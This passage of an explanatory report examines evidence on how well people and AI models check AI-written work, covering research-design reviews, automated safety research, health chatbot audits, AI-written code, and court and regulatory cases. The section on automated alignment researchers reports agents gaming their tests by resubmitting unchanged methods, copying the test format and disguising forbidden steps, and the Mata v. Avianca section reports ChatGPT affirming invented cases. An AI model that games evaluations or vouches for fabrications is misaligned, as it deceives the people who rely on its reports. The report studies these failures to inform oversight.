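Its comparison with human research is less well supported. Human scientists also write for reviewers' approval, share assumptions and follow fashions. For example, physicists long believed that an ether carried light waves. Experiments are needed to find out whether AI-written research would contain more undetected errors than human research. Bowkis and colleagues also accept that many of the errors current models make are fairly easy to catch.

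### Models as reviewers of research designs

If people cannot read everything, models will have to do some of the reviewing. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) tested how well models do this. They took experiments from papers that leading machine learning conferences had selected for special presentation, and had a model plant one flaw in a copy of each design. The typical design was about 1,050 words long, and the flaw changed 2% of the text. The reviewing models had to pick the sounder design from each of 1,858 pairs.

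Some flaws made a comparison unfair, for instance by giving one method more tuning than another. In others, the method had access to information it should not have had, or the measurement did not match the claim. Each model received every pair twice, with the order of the designs reversed the second time. In a separate test on 1,000 of the pairs, each model scored each design alone.

| Test | Claude Opus 5 | Random guessing |
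|---|---|---|
| Chose the sounder design in both orders | 77.9% | 25% |
| Gave the sounder design a higher score when it saw each alone | 68.8% | 50% |

Opus 5 was one of the two strongest models on the main test and the best at scoring designs alone. Scoring a design alone is closer to real review, because a reviewer seldom has a clean copy of the same proposal for comparison. Every model was 4 to 19 percentage points less accurate when it saw designs alone than side by side.

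The models often identified the flaw but excused it. One pointed out that the captions in a tampered design would leak information to the method, but preferred that design because it disclosed the leak. Others favoured a flawed choice because it was standard practice or because the proposal described it in more detail. Lay users make a similar mistake when they treat statistics or the mere presence of links as signs of quality.

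The order in which the two designs appeared also affected the models' answers. Claude Opus 4.6 was right about 66% of the time on average, but it chose the sounder design in both orders for only 43% of the pairs. Some models reported less confidence when the original came second, even on pairs they got right both times. Whenever a model compares two plans, it is therefore worth repeating the comparison with the order swapped, as in the early tiers of the reliance certificate.

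Models might score higher or lower on real proposals than on this test. Ebadian and colleagues had removed pairs that a group of models found easy, which lowers the scores. Some of the models' errors may also be defensible, because the researchers estimated that 86% of the pairs contained a real and important flaw, based on a sample reviewed by people with graduate training in machine learning. Real proposals, however, can have several interacting weaknesses, which would make them harder to review. The study does not show whether people would do better than Opus 5, because the human reviewers knew that one design in each pair had been tampered with and later saw the intended flaw.

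On 896 harder pairs of designs, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better when told that one design contained a flaw, and better still when told what kind of flaw to look for. But every pair contained a flaw, so this does not show how often the same instruction would lead a model to invent one in a sound design. The models also did better when given separate reviews that sorted each design's problems by severity, without revealing that anyone had planted a flaw. For the spill procedure, this suggests asking a second model to list and rank the problems before it gives an overall verdict.

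*Can LLM design high-quality experiments?* (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion about models as judges. On 60 tasks, a model's scores for experiment designs agreed with a human expert's about as well as a second human rater's would. Both results can be true because that model compared the designs with the published experiment, including whether they used the same measurements, while the models in *Tampered ML* had to decide which design was sounder without a reference answer. Agreement with one expert also does not prove that the model or the expert was right.

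### What happens when the research has a test

The closest thing to a reply to Bowkis and colleagues is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), which reports an experiment on problems that are easier to measure. The experiment covered ten known model faults that have public tests, including deception, sycophancy and making claims that a source does not support. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed ways to train each fault out of small open models, tried each method for about 30 minutes on one processor, and used the scores to decide what to try next.

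The researchers took precautions against methods that only appeared to work. They kept one test for each fault hidden from the agents, rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities, and had another model read the code before each run. On the hidden test, the leading method for each of the ten faults did better than no extra training.

For seven of the faults, Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety research, who had up to eight hours to develop each one. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents needed an average of 6.4 hours to overtake it. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the agents had a large advantage. The agents could learn from their results, and their best method was the best of roughly 150 attempts, while the people never saw how their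 ideas performed. In another 30 runs, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own.

Some agents tried to exploit the tests instead of improving their methods. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score, while others imitated the test's format in their training data or disguised a forbidden step. None of the methods the researchers reported came from a cheating attempt. The 2.4% includes only cheating that their monitoring software flagged, and the researchers note that a more determined agent could do more to hide it.

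They also tested whether a weaker model could improve a stronger one, which the larger plan depends on. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had already received some alignment training. After training on this data, the early version scored 65% on a test covering all ten faults, compared with 72% for the released model, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training.

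This is good evidence that agents can already do useful safety research when a reliable test exists. It does not refute most of the argument by Bowkis and colleagues, because people chose the faults and the tests, and still have to judge what a better score means for a system in use. Chen and colleagues cite that argument and accept that their results may not extend to research that is hard to judge. They also point out that agents have no target when a fault is too new or too rare for anyone to have written a test for it, and scores will not show that the fault was missed.

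Experiments could settle more of this disagreement. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving non-specialists tasks that normally only specialists can judge. Researchers would know the right answers, so they could see which kinds of help enable non-specialists to find them. They also propose having one team use an agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers while another team uses its own agents to look for them. This would give AI safety research a measured detection rate, as the manager gets by planting mistakes in practice procedures.

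## Audits, usage records and surveys of real use

Experimenters know which answers are wrong because they planted the errors or chose questions with known answers. They also decide how many drafts each person reviews. At work, a reviewer may have fifty drafts waiting, and the model may have changed since last month. Audits, company records and surveys provide more information about these conditions, but they usually lack a known right answer or a similar group of people working without the model.

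### Audits of health chatbots

In an audit, experts put questions to a tool that people already use and grade its answers. Nicholas Tiller and colleagues published one in *BMJ Open* in April 2026. They asked five chatbots 50 questions each about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. They called an answer problematic if a layperson who followed it without professional guidance could plausibly come to harm or choose an ineffective treatment. Hedrih reports in *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test, returning inaccurate and fabricated advice* (2026) that 49.6% of the 250 answers were problematic and 19.6% were highly problematic.

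These figures do not show how often chatbots give bad health advice in general. Tiller and colleagues wrote the questions, such as "Does 5G cause cancer?" and "Is the carnivore diet healthy?", to push the chatbots towards misinformation. The models, tested in February 2025, were also old, ranging from ChatGPT 3.5 (November 2022) to Gemini 2.0, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 (all December 2024).

According to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, open-ended questions led to 40 highly problematic answers, about four fifths of the total. These questions typically asked for a list, while closed questions often had one correct answer. A list of supplements does little harm as a source of ideas to look up, but it can do more if the reader treats it as a plan and buys them without checking.

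Newer models do better on ordinary questions, though audits still find errors. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* put 11 questions about a wrist injury to Copilot, Gemini 3.5 Flash, ChatGPT 5.5 and Perplexity. Eight of the 44 answers, all from Copilot and Gemini, contained something inaccurate or misleading, but none contained potentially harmful advice. Penn State's *Calling Doctor GPT* reports nearly 76% accuracy on everyday health questions. The audits used different questions and defined errors differently, so the drop in error rates from 50% to 24% or 18% does not measure progress.

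References remain a weak point. In *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information*, ChatGPT invented between 18.2% and 50.0% of its references, and DeepSeek invented between 10.0% and 58.3%. Claude gave no specific references for 70% of the questions, which is unhelpful, but a reader can at least see that a reference is missing.

### A test on emergencies

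OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026, and within weeks reported about 40 million daily users. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested whether it recommended the right level of care. Unlike most audits, theirs had correct answers to check against, because three physicians independently set the urgency of 60 written cases using guidelines from 56 medical societies. The researchers then presented each case in 16 versions, changing details such as the patient's race, gender or insurance, which produced 960 answers.

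ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of the emergencies. It recognised strokes and severe allergic reactions but missed cases of diabetic ketoacidosis, which most physicians also overlooked in the simulation of faulty message drafts. It recommended overly urgent care in 65% of the non-urgent cases, according to the American Academy of Family Physicians article *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*. It did well on cases of intermediate urgency. Part of this pattern comes from the urgency scale, because a cautious answer in the middle can be at most slightly wrong for an intermediate case but may be badly wrong for an emergency.

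ChatGPT Health's explanations were sometimes better than its advice. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes an asthma case in which the tool identified early signs of respiratory failure in its explanation but still advised waiting. A reader who checked only whether the explanation made medical sense might have accepted the advice.

The way people described a case also mattered. The epocrates article *ChatGPT under-triages high-risk emergencies in structured evaluation* reports that the odds of a less urgent recommendation were nearly 12 times as high when someone played down the symptoms. The manager of the chemical store should therefore avoid opening with "It's only a small spill".

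The test had no comparison group of doctors or of people using a search engine, so it does not show whether ChatGPT Health makes people safer or less safe overall. It also used written cases, while real patients may leave out important details, as they did in the Oxford study. Because 16 versions of one case are not independent, the 960 answers provide less evidence than their number might suggest.

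### Real references, wrong summaries

OpenEvidence is an AI tool that searches the medical literature to answer clinicians' questions. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, checked all 4,979 citations in its answers to 150 questions and found no confirmed fabrications. They did not test whether the cited papers supported the answers.

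In a pharmacy study from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, researchers asked OpenEvidence specific questions about drug treatment and found inaccuracies both in its answers and in its summaries of sources, according to WHSLA's *Article of Interest* (2026), a post on a Wisconsin health librarians' blog. The post gives no error rate or version number, so it establishes that these errors occur but not how common they are. Clinicians who only confirm that a cited paper exists would miss them.

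Other tests of OpenEvidence have been more favourable. *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test* (Jia, Omar and colleagues, 2026) found that it tended towards caution in a triage test modelled on the one for ChatGPT Health. Connecticut Hospital Association's *Daily News Clip* (2026) describes a study in which physicians rated OpenEvidence above three general-purpose models on more than 600 questions, though other research had found the opposite. Jean Feng of the University of California, San Francisco, suggested that the choice of questions might explain the conflict. The questions in the physician-rated study came from real users, which is a strength, but the company supplied them, and people tend to ask a tool the questions it handles well.

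An audit's error rate applies only to the questions it tested. A business that wants an error rate for its own work should have an expert grade the AI's answers to a random sample of its staff's questions.

### When checking takes longer than writing

Some hospitals use models to draft doctors' replies to the many messages patients send through online portals. Researchers at Dartmouth College studied this task using 146,000 conversations between patients and clinicians at a large health system. They concluded that physicians may spend longer editing a draft than writing a reply themselves, according to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*.

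That conclusion is plausible, but the study didn't measure anyone's time. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, 2026) used 144,000 of the 146,000 conversations to train models and drew their test messages only from the remaining 2,000. They compared each model's draft with a reply written by a clinician, and estimated how much the clinician would have to delete and add to turn the draft into that reply.

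Three small models with no special preparation did badly at drafting replies to 300 real messages. On average, only about 7% of a draft's content matched the clinician's reply, and the draft covered 26% of what the clinician wanted to say. Drafts and replies agreed much more often on general themes, such as medical planning or showing empathy. The researchers tested larger models, including Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, only on a separate set of 100 partly synthetic messages. Two good clinicians may answer the same message differently, so a mismatch is not always an error.

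The models were particularly poor at asking patients for more information. A 32-year-old woman taking medicine for acid reflux was worried about constant nausea. The draft suggested that the medicine might require changes to her diet. A physician replaced this with a question about whether she could be pregnant. A physician who only edited the wording would not have added that question, because nothing in the draft pointed to it.

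Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author of the study, says colleagues save about 25% of their time on shorter messages by using drafts. He guesses that drafts bring a substantial benefit only if physicians edit less than 30% of the content.

A hypothetical example shows how this affects the incentive to review. Suppose a physician spends two minutes reading a message and checking the patient's chart, then three minutes writing a reply. Checking a draft properly still requires the first two minutes, plus one to read the draft and some time to edit it.

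| What the physician does | Draft needs light edits | Draft needs heavy edits |
|---|---|---|
| Writes the reply | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Checks the draft against the chart and edits it | 4 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Skims the draft and sends it | 1 minute | 1 minute |

If half the drafts need heavy edits, careful checking takes 5.5 minutes on average, and the physician would be better off ignoring the drafts. Skimming saves four minutes every time. A large time saving at a clinic may therefore mean that physicians have stopped checking.

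Better drafts only partly solve this. If one draft in ten needs heavy edits, careful checking takes 4.3 minutes on average and saves 42 seconds per message. Skimming still saves four minutes and now seldom leads to an obvious mistake. An employer who judges the tool by time saved, or by the share of drafts sent unedited, rewards the physicians who check least. Measuring the quality of a random sample of sent messages would be safer, as would letting physicians discard any draft that would take longer to fix than to replace.

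### What people say about checking

Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 187 ChatGPT users, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, from December 2024 to January 2025 about how they dealt with false answers. In the survey, 38% said they always verified the information they received, 51% did so selectively and 11% never did. A quarter said they decided whether to check based on the possible consequences of a mistake. One participant checked more when an error would matter more, when the subject was unfamiliar and when the answer seemed illogical.

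The first two of those reasons fit the rule for when review is worthwhile. The third is less reliable, because a wrong answer from a model often seems logical. Some participants said they verified everything but then admitted that they accepted ChatGPT's summaries without question. The survey showed participants an example of a false answer, which may have made some of them more cautious in their replies. Ryser and colleagues recruited through their university, LinkedIn and email, so the percentages may not apply to other users.

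A larger 2025 study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, cited by Ryser and colleagues, found that 66% of employees relied on AI output without checking its accuracy, and that more than half reported mistakes at work from relying on it too much. Ryser's survey gives a similar figure, 62%, when selective checkers are counted with those who never checked, since selective checkers also rely on unchecked output some of the time. The wording of the question may explain much of the apparent difference between the two surveys.

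Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports on a 2026 survey of 637 scientists. Among those who saved time by using AI, 89% spent more than a tenth of the time saved on checking its output, and 46% spent more than a quarter. For someone who saves seven hours a week, about the average in the survey, a tenth is 42 minutes and a quarter is an hour and 45 minutes. These scientists appear to check more than the employees in KPMG's study, though time spent checking is not a measure of how many errors they found.

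None of these surveys compared what people said with what they did. In the experiment with the fictional chatbot Theta, 61% of participants never opened a source, while only 11% of Ryser's users said they never verified anything. The groups and tasks differed, and people may take more care with their own work than with a researcher's questions. Still, a manager who wants to know whether staff check a model's advice should look for a record of the checks, such as which line of the data sheet someone used.

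### More ideas than scientists can test

The same survey of scientists found that checking ideas now limits some research more than finding them does. About 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to a later stage of research, such as physical experiments or data collection. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) combined the survey with 15 million anonymised interactions with Google's Gemini models and an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised scientific models.

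A laboratory with 200 hypotheses to choose from may find better ones to test than a laboratory with 20, so a growing backlog is not necessarily a bad sign. But the laboratory has to choose well, and in the experiment by Si and colleagues, reviewers' opinions of a proposal only weakly predicted how the finished project would turn out. Having more ideas also does not necessarily lead to bolder research, since scientists in this survey reported a tilt towards safer questions.

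The bottleneck matters less in mathematics, where computers can check proofs, than in biology, where checking a prediction about a protein may require making the protein and testing it in a living system. Automated laboratories can help with some chemistry experiments, but they are expensive and much harder to use for animal research.

The results are respondents' own estimates. Codreanu and colleagues mostly work for Google, which sells AI. They recruited the scientists through online panels, where frequent AI users may be overrepresented. The survey also cannot separate the effect of AI from other causes of a backlog, such as a shortage of money or laboratory staff.

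### Code that no person reviews

Software companies keep unusually good records of review. A programmer normally submits each change as a *pull request*, which colleagues can comment on, approve or reject before it joins the main code. The system records these actions, so researchers can study them without having to ask reviewers what they did.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at one company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year by using AI. The company reached the target in the tenth month. By then, it was labelling about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

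Total pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of human reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. Software took over much of the review.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Received a written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
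| Reviewed by an AI system | About 19% | About 84% |

People reviewed more pull requests after the change, even though the share they reviewed fell. For every 100 pull requests before the change, there were about 310 afterwards, so the number with a written human comment rose from about 39 to 65, and the number that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to 99. A reviewer may read code carefully and approve it without comment, so the records cannot show exactly how much scrutiny the company lost.

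The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. After an AI-written change, developers were also no more likely to fix a bug in the same part of the company's code than to add a new feature there. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, and it casts doubt on the assumption that every change needs a human reader. The AI reviewers may have caught many of the errors, the models that wrote the code may have made fewer, or much of the earlier human review may have added little.

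The reversal rate is weaker evidence that the new code was as good as the old. Developers reverse a change only after someone notices a serious problem, so the rate misses code that works today but will be hard to maintain. Bug fixes per developer rose to 2.6 times their earlier level, compared with 1.8 times for pull requests in general. He and colleagues could not tell whether the extra fixes addressed old faults or new ones introduced by AI. They had no similar company with full human review for comparison, so nobody knows how many faults such a review would have caught.

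Unlike a chemical store, the company could also test a change automatically, watch for failures and undo the change within minutes. If a faulty spill procedure injures someone, reversing it protects only the next person. The stable reversal rate therefore supports reducing human review of changes that are easy to test and undo, but it provides little evidence about procedures for rare accidents.

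After a person began reviewing them, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to be merged into the main code or closed than other pull requests of similar size by the same author. They received slightly more comments but went through no more rounds of revision. Developers may have chosen AI for more complicated work, so this does not prove that AI-written code is harder to review, but it does suggest that writing code faster had not made reviewing it faster.

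He and his colleagues recommend setting targets for how much people review, and how thoroughly, alongside any target for output. They also advise companies to decide in advance which changes can go through without a human reading them. Before asking a model for twenty new procedures, the manager of the chemical store could decide that a new rota for sweeping the floor can be posted without review. Anything that involves mixing, moving or cleaning up chemicals would wait until the chemist has reviewed it, however long the queue becomes.

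## Cases of unreviewed advice, and the rules that require review

Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a drug maker in Livonia, Michigan, relied on AI-written documents that nobody at the firm had properly reviewed. Inspectors from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) visited the factory in October 2025. FDA's warning letter of April 2, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), describes how the firm used AI agents to help it comply with the agency's rules. The agents had written its drug specifications, procedures and master production records, which tell staff how to make each batch.

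The firm had also sold its drugs without *process validation*, which means gathering evidence that a manufacturing process reliably makes products of the right quality. When the inspectors pointed this out, the firm said it had not known about the requirement because, in the FDA's paraphrase, the agent "never told you it was required".

Nobody could have found this omission from the AI's documents alone, because every specification and procedure could have been accurate without showing that a whole stage of work was missing. The regulation would not have helped a beginner much either. The section the FDA cited, 21 CFR 211.100, requires written procedures designed to assure a drug's quality, but it does not use the word "validation", which the agency explains in separate guidance. Someone at the firm had to know already that drug makers validate their processes, or ask a person who did.

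The FDA did not publish the firm's prompts and blacked out details of the agents, so outsiders cannot tell how badly the AI performed. If the firm asked only for a set of specifications, the agent may have done what it was asked. If the firm asked what it had to do before selling a drug, leaving out validation was a serious mistake. A good consultant would probably have mentioned validation in either case.

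AI also cannot explain most of what the inspectors found, and the firm would probably have broken the rules without it. The inspectors saw insects, filth and leaves in the factory, and a loading door that opened straight from the manufacturing area to the outside. The firm released products without testing them for harmful microbes and trusted its suppliers' certificates without checking that they were reliable. It did not properly test ingredients at risk of a kind of contamination that has killed people elsewhere. It was also selling unapproved treatments for shingles and genital herpes.

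Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing*, quotes Kalie Richardson, a lawyer who thinks the FDA objected to the lack of review, not to using AI for drafting. Richardson said nobody at the firm knew enough to notice when the AI was wrong. She also called the documents completely inaccurate, but the FDA's letter did not list any false statements in them. The agency treated the failure to review the documents as a violation in itself, so the firm would have been at fault even if the AI had made no mistakes.

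### The man who ate sodium bromide

A 60-year-old man went to an emergency department because he believed his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating and had tried to escape, and the hospital held him for psychiatric care. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a case report by Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, reports that doctors traced his illness to bromide, once common in sedatives. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, more than 200 times the top of the normal range. He recovered over three weeks in hospital.

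As he improved, the man explained what he had done. He had read that table salt (sodium chloride) was bad for him, and the advice he found was all about cutting down on sodium. He had studied nutrition at college and decided to experiment by cutting out chloride instead. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of salt for three months.

The blood test is strong evidence that bromide had poisoned him. The evidence about ChatGPT's role is much weaker, because Eichenberger and colleagues never saw the conversation. They worked out from the dates that he had used either ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0. They reported that he had read that bromide could replace chloride, "though likely for other purposes, such as cleaning". ChatGPT may have correctly answered a general chemistry question, which the man then applied to food. Or he may have said that he planned to eat the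 substitute, and received either a dangerous recommendation or a warning that he ignored. The case report doesn't show which of these happened, or whether he would have eaten salt as usual if he had never asked.

Eichenberger and colleagues put a similar question to ChatGPT 3.5. Its answer included bromide and a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. The man could therefore have received such an answer, but this test does not show whether he did, or how the models of late 2026 would reply.

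Bromide is a reasonable entry on a list of chemicals that can replace chloride, but it became dangerous when the man treated the list as dietary advice. He could have checked its safety without expertise in chemistry by looking up what sodium bromide does to people or asking a pharmacist.

### Two lawyers and six invented judgments

The man had no expert checking his plan, and Purolea seems to have had none either. By contrast, two qualified lawyers were responsible for the work in *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal case in New York. One of them, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT to research a passenger's injury claim against an airline, and cited six non-existent judgments in a court filing of March 2023. He was not admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing, without reading any of the judgments it cited.

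The airline's lawyers could not find the judgments, and the court ordered LoDuca to produce them. Schwartz went back to ChatGPT for the text, and he and LoDuca filed what it wrote. Schwartz had also asked whether one of the cases was real, and ChatGPT had replied that it was. In June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, but held that lawyers remain responsible for the accuracy of what they file. The two lawyers had made their position worse by continuing to stand by the judgments after others questioned them.

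A trainee with access to a legal database could have found the error in minutes by searching for the six case names. LoDuca relied on Schwartz, a colleague with about 30 years' experience, and Schwartz relied on ChatGPT, so LoDuca's signature gave the court no independent check. The chemical store has the same problem if its manager signs a spill procedure because the chemist has seen it, and the chemist only skimmed it because the manager seemed happy with it.

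Cases like these show how a failure can happen, but not how often it does. Courts have dealt with more than 1,500 cases involving material that AI made up, but nobody has counted the filings in which lawyers used AI. The rate would be about 0.15% if there were a million such filings, and about 0.015% if there were ten million.

The number of known cases also depends on how easy an error is to prove. The other side in a lawsuit has a reason to look up an invented judgment and will fail to find it, but a misleading summary of a real judgment may pass for an ordinary weak argument. A blood test revealed the bromide, and inspectors who happened to visit Purolea discovered the missing validation. Successes are even less visible, since no medical journal would publish a report about someone who asked a chatbot about eating bromide, was told not to, and stayed well.

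### Who has to review what

The rules below all call for some kind of human check, but differ in who does it and when.

| Rule | Who reviews | What they review | When | Who answers for errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US drug manufacturing, 21 CFR 211.22 | The firm's quality unit | Procedures and specifications that affect a drug's quality | Before use | The manufacturer |
| US federal courts, Rule 11 | The lawyer who signs | The facts and law in a filing | Before filing | The lawyer and usually the law firm |
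| Utah's acne pilot | Physicians | Every prescription at first, later a sample | Before sending at first, later afterwards | The company, with the clinicians' position less settled |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Trained people chosen by the organisation using the system | High-risk AI systems and their output | During use | Developer and user for their own duties under the Act; other laws cover most compensation |
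| Anthropic's usage policy | A qualified professional | Advice to consumers in fields such as law and health care | Before it reaches the consumer | The business providing the advice |
| OpenAI's terms | The user, with a licensed professional for some advice | Output the user intends to rely on | Before relying on it | Mostly the user |

The drug rule, which is decades older than language models, makes a firm's quality unit responsible for approving or rejecting procedures and specifications, whoever drafted them. The FDA told Purolea that if it resumes production and uses AI for this work, an authorised person from the unit must review and clear "any output or recommendations from an AI agent".

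Clearing the agent's output would not necessarily have fixed Purolea's main problem, because the agent had produced nothing about validation. The unit also had to know what the law required, and Purolea's unit had failed to make sure that anyone reviewed batch records before the drugs went on sale. The FDA also recommended that the firm hire a qualified consultant to audit the whole operation. This seems more useful for catching omissions, because an audit starts from what a drug factory needs instead of from what the AI wrote.

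Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that its claims have a proper basis, as far as the lawyer can tell after a reasonable inquiry. The American Bar Association advised in *Formal Opinion 512* (2024) that how much a lawyer needs to check an AI tool's output depends on the tool and the task. This is sensible, but lawyers seldom know the tools' error rates, which they would need to apply the advice. That hardly matters for invented citations, because looking up every citation takes little effort.

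Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is unusual in naming automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. It requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of this bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. For most systems that identify people at a distance by their faces or other physical features, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Another article requires organisations using high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

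The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026). They now start on December 2, 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws. Awareness of automation bias may also achieve little by itself, since physicians with 20 hours of AI training still followed planted errors. The requirement for two separate confirmations is more demanding because it specifies something people must do.

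A general chatbot that drafts a spill procedure would not normally count as a high-risk system, so Article 14 would probably not apply to the manager's request.

Developers' terms leave similar gaps. Anthropic's usage policy, in effect from September 2025, requires a qualified professional to review advice in high-risk fields before it reaches a consumer. This requirement doesn't seem to cover a procedure that a business writes for its own staff. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibit tailored advice that requires a licence, such as legal or medical advice, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved.

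OpenAI also asks users to protect themselves. Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* reports that when a reporter asked about the bromide case, a spokesperson pointed to terms under which the services are not for diagnosing or treating any health condition, and users should not rely on the output as a sole source. Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* quotes a similar term for ChatGPT for Healthcare, under which clinicians should always verify the information and exercise "independent professional judgment".

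Such terms help settle who is to blame after something goes wrong, but do less to prevent it because few people read them before asking a question. A warning in the reply itself would have been more likely to reach the man who took bromide. OpenAI told Live Science in 2025 that it was training its products to prompt people to seek professional advice.

### Utah's shrinking review

Utah is testing how much human review a medical AI system needs. The state can agree not to enforce certain licensing rules against a company that is trying out a new service. Under one agreement, Nolla Health began using AI on October 5, 2026 to prescribe acne medicine without a doctor writing the prescription. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), patients scan their faces and enter their medical history, and the app chooses from eight creams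 and gels. Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* adds that the pilot is limited to adults with mild to moderate acne and excludes people who are pregnant or have weakened immune systems.

| Stage | Patients | Physicians' review |
|---|---|---|
| First | The first 100 | Every prescription, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Second | The next 400 | Every prescription, after the AI has sent it |
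| Final | Everyone after that | A sample of at least 10%, after the AI has sent them |

Published accounts agree on this outline but differ on some details. KDXU's *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions* describes the final check as weekly, while HealthDay describes it as monthly. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* puts the second stage at about 500 patients.

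Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) lists two conditions that Nolla must meet to advance, besides reaching the next number. The AI's prescriptions must match the reviewing physicians' decisions at least 95% of the time, and the AI must never miss a "hard stop", meaning a reason a patient should not have the drug. The state must then approve the move.

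These conditions are stricter than most, but 100 patients are too few to establish much. If the AI matches the physicians in 95 cases, its true rate of agreement could be from about 89% to 98%. The test for hard stops is even less certain, because only some patients will have one. If ten of the first 100 do and the AI catches all ten, it could still miss up to about a quarter of hard stops in the long run. Agreement is also weaker evidence if the physicians see the AI's choice before making their own.

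The final stage checks only a random sample, so it will miss most isolated errors. If three prescriptions in a thousand were dangerous, a 10% sample would miss all three about 73% of the time.

This may be acceptable for acne creams. Nolla's chief executive told reporters that the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, which patients can notice and which usually go away when they stop using the cream. Nolla must also report adverse events to the state within 24 hours, according to Cybernews. By the rule for when review is worthwhile, a small and mostly reversible harm doesn't justify an expensive check. That reasoning would not apply to a riskier drug. Nolla's chief medical adviser told KSL that the company is exploring birth control, and a good record with acne creams would be poor evidence that an AI system could spot a patient at risk of blood clots.

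The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes Nolla fully responsible for monitoring and operating the service, and bars it from using its terms of service to escape liability for harm from the AI's output. This is nearly the opposite of asking users to verify everything themselves. But in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), the Stanford health law professor Michelle Mello explained that courts had not yet had to decide who is responsible when an AI system makes a prescribing error.

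Utah's first such pilot had a rougher start. In January 2026 the state made an agreement with Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) sent the state a letter of protest. *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) reports that the board recommended suspending the program because renewing a prescription requires a fresh clinical assessment. Eleven of the board's 14 members had signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The state kept the pilot but dropped two drugs from its list. In November a licensed practitioner was still authorising every request, so a plan to reduce review in stages may reduce it slowly.

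### Does a required reviewer make a bad system look safe?

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) argues that rules like these can do harm. He surveyed 41 laws, proposals and official documents from around the world and found three approaches to human oversight.

| Approach | Documents | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine | 20 | A token human step is enough to avoid the restriction |
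| Stress that a person has discretion | 14 | People often override a system when it is right and follow it when it is wrong |
| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | None defines what counts as meaningful |

Green first argues that people cannot reliably do what these policies require. For example, London police using live facial recognition judged the computer's matches correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges do override risk-scoring software, but often to detain people it recommended releasing.

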